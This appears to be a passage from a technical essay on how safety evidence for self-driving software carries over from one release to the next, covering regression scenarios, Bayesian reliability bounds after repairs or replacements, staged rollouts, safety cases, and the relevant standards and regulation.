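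When Xiao and colleagues tested a different planner against their already trained attackers, 86% to 88% of the resulting collisions were still avoidable. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether there were as many collisions as with the original planner. The attackers also react to the tested car, so unlike a stored scenario, they can adjust to a new release.

One way to deal with ageing scenarios is to store a family of variants instead of a single scenario. Cao and colleagues built Bug2Scenario to do this. A language model describes what caused a failure, then proposes changes to the weather, route or traffic that should preserve the cause. Fixed rules turn the proposals into runnable scenarios, and people review the results. Of 180 variants, 65 clearly reproduced the original mechanism and another 34 did so partly or doubtfully. When the model received only a summary of the scenario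 and the type of failure, 53 clearly reproduced it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In one case, a variant generated from this limited information produced a red-light violation instead of a collision, so it couldn't be used to check whether the collision had been fixed. Cao and colleagues call the variants reliable regression assets, but only about a third clearly preserved the mechanism, so each one needs checking before it enters a test suite. They also didn't test the variants on an updated driving system.

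Another option is to repeat the search for each release. Lee extended adaptive stress testing to look for situations in which one system fails and another doesn't. If the two systems are the old and new releases, the method can search for regressions. Lee demonstrated adaptive stress testing on a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions, not on driving software.

Ageing affects estimates as well as stored tests, because a *q* tuned to the old release may be too narrow for the new one. Suppose the old release in the invented example fails only when the car ahead brakes, and the new release fixes this but now hits the pedestrian. The failure rate has quadrupled, from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 8 × 10⁻⁷. But 10,000 runs of the new release with the old *q* will almost certainly show no failures, so the regression will look like a complete fix.

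Feng and colleagues found no such problem when they tested a second driving model in the same trained traffic without adjusting the traffic. The estimate was accurate and still took about a thousand times fewer tests than plain sampling. Both models drove in the same highway simulation and may have crashed in similar situations. A team can't assume that a retrained release will fail in situations similar to those where the old one failed, so it should search for new failures first and widen *q* to include any it finds.

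## What evidence a new release inherits from the old one

When a team repeats its search for failures with every release, each set of results describes one release. Miles driven on public roads are harder to assign to a single release because developers replace the software while the miles accumulate.

In October 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about 2 million miles a week, so a release in service for six weeks would have driven about 12 million miles. The pace has since almost doubled. Sherwood News' *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week* gives a total of 171 million miles at the end of 2025. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives 271.3 million by the end of June 2026, with growth of about 50 million a quarter. That is roughly 3.8 million miles a week, or 23 million in six weeks.

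At that pace, the total passed 275 million miles in July 2026, which is how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. Newspapers were still reporting 170 million miles in the spring, but that was the total at the end of 2025. The calculation assumes a single failure rate, but the total combines miles from many software releases. Waymo doesn't appear to publish how often it replaces its software. In the school-bus recall, the August 2025 release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the hotfix followed seven to nine weeks later. Other releases may have come in between, so six weeks between releases is only a plausible assumption.

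### Three ways to count the old miles

Suppose a fleet has driven 271 million miles without a certain kind of severe failure, and a new release adds 23 million more, also without one. The rule of three gives very different upper limits on the new release's failure rate depending on how many of the old miles count.

| Treatment of the old miles | Miles counted | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
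|---|---|---|
| Restart at zero | 23 million | 13 per 100 million miles |
| Carry over at a discount (20%) | 77 million | 3.9 per 100 million miles |
| Carry over in full | 294 million | 1.0 per 100 million miles |

Applying all of the old release's evidence to the new one assumes that the update left the failure rate unchanged. NHTSA noted that Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles by July 2025, but a behaviour introduced in the August release could not have appeared in those miles.

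Restarting the count at zero with each release avoids this mistake but discards relevant evidence, such as evidence about brakes and sensors that the update didn't touch. It also leaves too few miles to measure the rarest outcomes, because a release would have to stay in service for about 71 weeks to gather 275 million miles of its own.

For more common outcomes, a release may not need inherited evidence. Waymo (2026) reports 841 fewer injury-causing crashes over its first 270 million miles than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 185 crashes for Waymo and about 1,026 for human drivers. At the same rates, a release would have about 16 such crashes in six weeks, and human drivers would have about 87. Six weeks could therefore be enough to show that a single release has fewer injury crashes than Waymo's human benchmark, if the benchmark is fair.

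Comparing a release with its predecessor takes more data. If the team raises an alarm at 24 or more injury crashes in six weeks, an unchanged crash rate would trigger it about 4% of the time. The team would have a 94% chance of detecting a doubled crash rate but only a 21% chance of detecting a 25% increase.

The 20% discount in the table is arbitrary, although discounting seems a sensible compromise for rare failures. Researchers at City, University of London have studied two versions of the problem that make the assumptions easier to see. In one, software failed during testing and was then repaired, and in the other, engineers believe a replacement is better than the old software.

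### After a failure and a repair

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, started from a real case, the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The utility wanted to test it on simulated demands (situations in which the software has to act) that were statistically like real ones, and so show that the probability of failure on a demand, *p*, was below 1 in 1,000.

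If every value of *p* is equally plausible before the test, then after *n* demands without a failure

probability that *p* is below *p*₀ = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)ⁿ⁺¹

For 99% confidence that *p* is below 0.001, the software has to handle 4,602 demands without a failure. If it fails before then, engineers must find and remove the fault, then decide how long the next test should be.

One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same test. Littlewood and Wright pointed out that this ignores the earlier failures. It also gives no credit for the demands that went well, which makes it seem more cautious than it is. Even software that nobody had repaired would eventually pass if it could retake the test often enough. With *p* at exactly 0.001, it would pass about one attempt in 100.

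Their alternative counts both the successes and the failure. The software needs 6,635 demands in total with one failure and 8,402 with two. The next test is therefore longer than the first if the failure came early, and shorter if it came late.

Littlewood and Wright preferred a second rule, which replaces the limit on *p* with a prediction. It might require a 99% chance that the next 46 demands will all succeed, which also takes 4,602 successful demands at the outset. After *n* demands with no failures, that chance is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 47). After one failure, the chance is close to the square of that fraction, so *n* has to roughly double, to 9,229.

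| First failure on demand number | Further demands if the test restarts | Further demands under the limit on *p* | Further demands under the prediction rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,602 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000 | 4,602 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 7,196 |
| 4,602 | 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

Under the prediction rule, the test after a failure is always longer than the original one. The rule also accounts for how bad the software might be if the claim is wrong. If we are 99% sure that *p* is below 0.001, there is still a 1% chance that it isn't, and *p* could then be as high as 1. Salako and Muhammad (2025) continue in this direction in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, where they calculate the worst-case probability that software will keep working without a failure.

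Littlewood and Wright derived similar rules for systems that run continuously, and these rules suit driving better. To show with 99% confidence that the failure rate is no more than one in 10 million miles, a fleet needs 46 million miles without a failure under the limit-based rule, or about 12 weeks at Waymo's pace. If one failure occurs, it needs 66 million miles in total, or about 17 weeks. Both periods are longer than the assumed life of a release, so the developer would have to combine miles from several releases even for this moderate target.

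The rules allow this only because they assume the repair leaves the failure rate unchanged. This assumption is pessimistic if the repair works, but Littlewood and Wright defended it because the removed fault may have caused only a tiny share of all failures. They acknowledged that their model left out the possibility of a repair introducing a new and worse fault, which would make the assumption optimistic. They thought regression testing would probably detect an unsuccessful repair.

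New faults in a learned component are hard to dismiss as exceptions. When Yan and colleagues retrained an image classifier on unchanged data, the new copy misclassified images that the old one had classified correctly, and these made up more than 6% of the test set. The rules also assume that demands are independent, which is more reasonable for reactor emergencies years apart than for daily traffic. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) develops conservative bounds that don't rely on independence.

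### When the new version is thought to be better

Engineers rarely know that an update has made the software no worse, but may be fairly confident that it hasn't. Other industries already rely on such judgements. French railway law requires a change to leave safety "at least equivalent", and one US approval route for medical devices requires substantial equivalence to a device already on the market. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out what an assessor can conclude from such confidence.

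Let *p*(old) and *p*(new) be the two versions' probabilities of failure on a demand. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that *p*(old) is at most 0.001, and 90% confident that *p*(new) is no higher than *p*(old). If both beliefs are true, then *p*(new) is also at most 0.001. The first is false with probability 5% and the second with probability 10%, so the chance that at least one is false can't exceed 15%. Therefore

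confidence in the new version ≥ 0.95 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.85

This holds however the two doubts are related. If they were independent, the probability that both beliefs are true would be 85.5%, so assuming independence would add almost nothing.

An 85% chance that the failure probability is below 0.001 is a weak basis for running a safety-critical system. In the worst case that the assessor's beliefs allow, there is a 15% chance that the new version always fails. The expected failure probability is then 15.1%, but testing the new version quickly rules out such extreme cases. These values come from applying the paper's formula to the same two beliefs.

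| Demands the new version has passed | Worst-case expected failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15.1% |
| 10 | 0.68% |
| 1,000 | 0.106% |
| 10,000 | 0.101% |

A modest number of tests therefore brings the worst case close to the old version's limit of 0.1%, but no amount of further testing brings it lower. The assessor has not claimed that the old version is better than that, so the worst case assumes that it isn't. Littlewood and colleagues get below this floor by assuming more about the old system, for example a full distribution for its failure probability or some chance that it has no faults. Assuming some chance of no faults may be defensible for a simple protection system, but hardly for software that drives in city traffic.

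Relying on evidence from the old version doesn't always reduce the testing needed. In one of the paper's examples, an assessor who is 90% confident that the new version is no worse needs 100,000 demands without a failure to support an expected failure probability of 1.14 in 10,000. Ordinary testing, with no inherited evidence, needs 40,394 to support the same figure as a 99% confidence limit. An expected value and a confidence limit are different claims, but the comparison shows how much testing a 10% doubt can add in a worst-case calculation.

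### Why full inheritance is optimistic even for a better version

Littlewood and colleagues show that an assessor who starts from the old version's failure probabilities and updates them with new tests can be too optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse.

Suppose the old version's failure probability is either 1 in 10 or 1 in a million, and both are equally likely. If the new version is identical, passing 1,000 tests practically rules out 1 in 10, and the expected failure probability falls to 1 in a million.

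Now suppose engineers reduce the failure probability in the bad case from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 and leave the good case unchanged. The new version is never worse than the old one, but the improvement has removed the failures that would have been easiest to find. In the bad case, the software now has a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, so passing them is much weaker evidence that it is good. The expected failure probability after the tests is about 2.7 in 10,000, or roughly 270 times as high as for the identical version.

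The effect is smaller but still noticeable in one of the paper's examples. After 100,000 successful tests, the expected failure probability is 0.9 in 100,000 when starting from the old distribution, but it can be as high as 2.6 in 100,000 for a new version that is certainly no worse than the old one.

### Where the 90% comes from

In this calculation, how much the old version's miles count toward the new release depends on how confident we are that the new release is no worse. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had put a number on that confidence. For bug fixes, they suggest that 50% may be conservative, because programmers are more likely to improve software than to harm it. With 95% confidence in the old version, the simple bound then guarantees only 45% confidence in the new one.

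They also warn that a more reliable component can make the whole system less reliable if its specification doesn't match what the system needs. For example, in the experiment by Li and colleagues, a new learned perception model that was about as informative as the old one cut the driving score by almost two-thirds. High confidence that a network has improved therefore doesn't justify the same confidence in the release.

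The assessor also needs to judge each scenario class separately, because a new release can be no worse than the old one overall and still be worse around school buses.

Driving in new areas adds another doubt. In October 2026, Waymo announced that it was adding nearly 250 square miles of territory in five metropolitan areas. If an assessor is 90% confident that the new streets are no harder than the old ones, the bound for a new release on those streets falls from 85% to 75%. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose engineers reused the inertial platform from Ariane 4 because they mistakenly believed the new conditions would be no more demanding.

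Doubts also accumulate from release to release. If a team starts with 95% confidence in the first version and has a 10% doubt about each update, the confidence that can be guaranteed falls to 5% after nine updates, or about a year at six weeks each. With a 2% doubt, it falls only to 77%. These are worst-case figures that assume no new testing. They suggest that old miles should count for less after each update, with a smaller reduction the better the team can show that the update did no harm.

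### What developers check before and after a release

Waymo described its release decisions in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). Before a major change, such as new software, a larger operating area or the removal of the human driver, the company asks whether the change would create an unreasonable risk. It uses expert judgement to consider the results of all its methods together, and delays the change if critical issues remain. It continues monitoring after the release. Waymo's 2026 post still refers to a formal safety review before deployment.

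*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes one of those methods, which tests how well the cars avoid collisions. Waymo runs the candidate release in simulation on a set of concrete scenarios, calculates collision and serious-injury measures, and compares the totals with its acceptance criteria. Before starting fully autonomous operations, Waymo also compares simulated results with test-track results from the same software. A new release inherits the scenarios and criteria, but Waymo has to produce new results for it.

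Developers can also gather evidence on public roads before the new release controls a car. In silent running, often called shadow mode, the new release receives live sensor data and plans its actions while the active release drives. This could reveal that the new release would move off while the active one is still waiting at a school bus. If the two releases planned noticeably different manoeuvres once every 1,000 miles, a fleet of Waymo's size would produce about 3,800 differences a week, and someone would have to judge which plan was better in each case. Silent running also has the same weakness as open-loop replay, because the car never follows the new plan.

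A staged rollout limits the damage from frequent faults by putting the new release in a few cars first. On 5% of a fleet that covers 3.8 million miles a week, it would drive about 190,000 miles a week. A fault that caused a failure every 100,000 miles would produce about two failures in the first week, instead of 38 across the whole fleet. But staging provides little evidence about rare faults. At Waymo's apparent rate of injury crashes, those cars would have one about every eight weeks, so the first stage can't show whether such crashes have become more common.

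If the new release performs badly, the developer can roll back to the old one, which has a known record and known faults. That record is most useful if nothing else has changed since. If the developer has entered a new city or changed how remote staff respond, the old release will be driving in conditions that its record doesn't cover.

### Safety cases

Developers can bring these kinds of evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks the overall claim into smaller ones and links each to evidence. After an update, the team can ask which smaller claims still hold, instead of discounting all the old evidence by the same amount. This invented example shows what might happen after a team retrains the perception network.

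| Claim | Existing evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes can stop the car within 30 metres from 40 mph | Track tests | Still holds |
| The car waits for school buses with flashing lights | Simulation and road miles with the old release | Needs new evidence |
| Simulated drivers behind the car react realistically | Comparisons with real traffic | Needs checking where the new release drives differently |
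| Staff can withdraw a release from the fleet within a day | Rehearsals | Still holds |

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) includes this kind of change impact analysis in a method for building safety cases. Software generates the diagrams of the argument from templates, so a team can update them step by step. The paper's case study is an end-to-end system from Wayve. In such a system, nearly every claim about driving depends on the same network, so after retraining, the team will have to re-examine most of the argument. With a modular system, the team has more chances to keep old evidence, provided the unchanged modules still work with the new one.

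The safety argument also needs maintenance when the software stays the same. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) holds that a deployed vehicle should always have a valid safety argument. It recommends tracking safety performance indicators, which are measurements with limits, such as the number of hard-braking events per 1,000 miles. Exceeding a limit can mean that the argument needs revision. New laws, new standards and incidents can also lead to revisions, but field data is the main source of them.

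### What practitioners report

Practitioners at one carmaker consider the reuse of evidence important, though not their most urgent problem. For *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 practitioners at the company, which is unnamed. Four of them proposed 12 questions about testing driving systems, and five rated the questions for importance and urgency. The question "How can we build reusable safety evidence across rapid ML iterations and OTA updates?" scored 3.8 out of 5, the fifth-highest rating. (OTA, or over-the-air, updates reach the car wirelessly.) The two highest-rated questions, both at 4.4, were how an end-to-end design changes testing and how to argue that testing of such a system is complete.

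Only five people rated the questions, so the order could easily change in another company. The literature search may be more informative. Song and colleagues looked for research on the top two questions. Starting from 1,389 papers, they found 16 relevant to the first question and one relevant to the second. All 16 were about generating critical scenarios. One presented CoCoMagic, the tool that compares old and new versions, which practitioners thought could support their regression testing. Discussing another tool, the practitioners said their infrastructure couldn't yet vary scenarios freely on a large scale, because many scenarios were still recorded logs.

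*In the Driver's Seat* (2026) is an interview study of how practitioners at several companies use test evidence to support release decisions. The practitioners relied mainly on scenario-based testing and on simulations with varying amounts of real hardware. They were less confident in the results because they were unsure whether the scenarios were adequate, whether the simulations were realistic and when the evidence was sufficient for a release. Both studies describe what engineers say about their work, not how well evidence from one release predicts the failures of the next. A developer could measure that by comparing its forecasts for past releases with what happened on the road.

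### What standards and laws ask for

The main technical standards require developers to keep attending to safety after an update, but they don't specify how much less the old evidence should count. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design or sensing isn't good enough for the situation. It requires developers to monitor such hazards in the field and to reassess the risk when they find new ones or change the system. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, extends the safety argument to training data, learned models and their behaviour in operation. The 2023 edition of UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centres on a safety case that the developer must keep up to date, with performance indicators to test its assumptions. The framework tested on Wayve's system relies on another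 document, ISO/TS 5083, for monitoring after deployment.

Legal approval is separate from these standards. In countries that apply UN vehicle regulations, UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to have a certified process for managing software updates and to check whether an update affects an approved system. If it does, the manufacturer may need an extension of the approval or a new one. UN negotiators built their draft of a broader regulation for automated driving around a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring in service.

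US federal law doesn't require NHTSA's approval before a release, so a developer has to decide for itself how many of the old release's miles to count as evidence for the new one. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA can act if a defect appears. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it, normally within five working days, and remedy it free of charge. This applies even if a software update has already corrected the defect, which is why Waymo's school-bus recall came after the whole fleet had the hotfix. NHTSA can order further action if the remedy proves inadequate.
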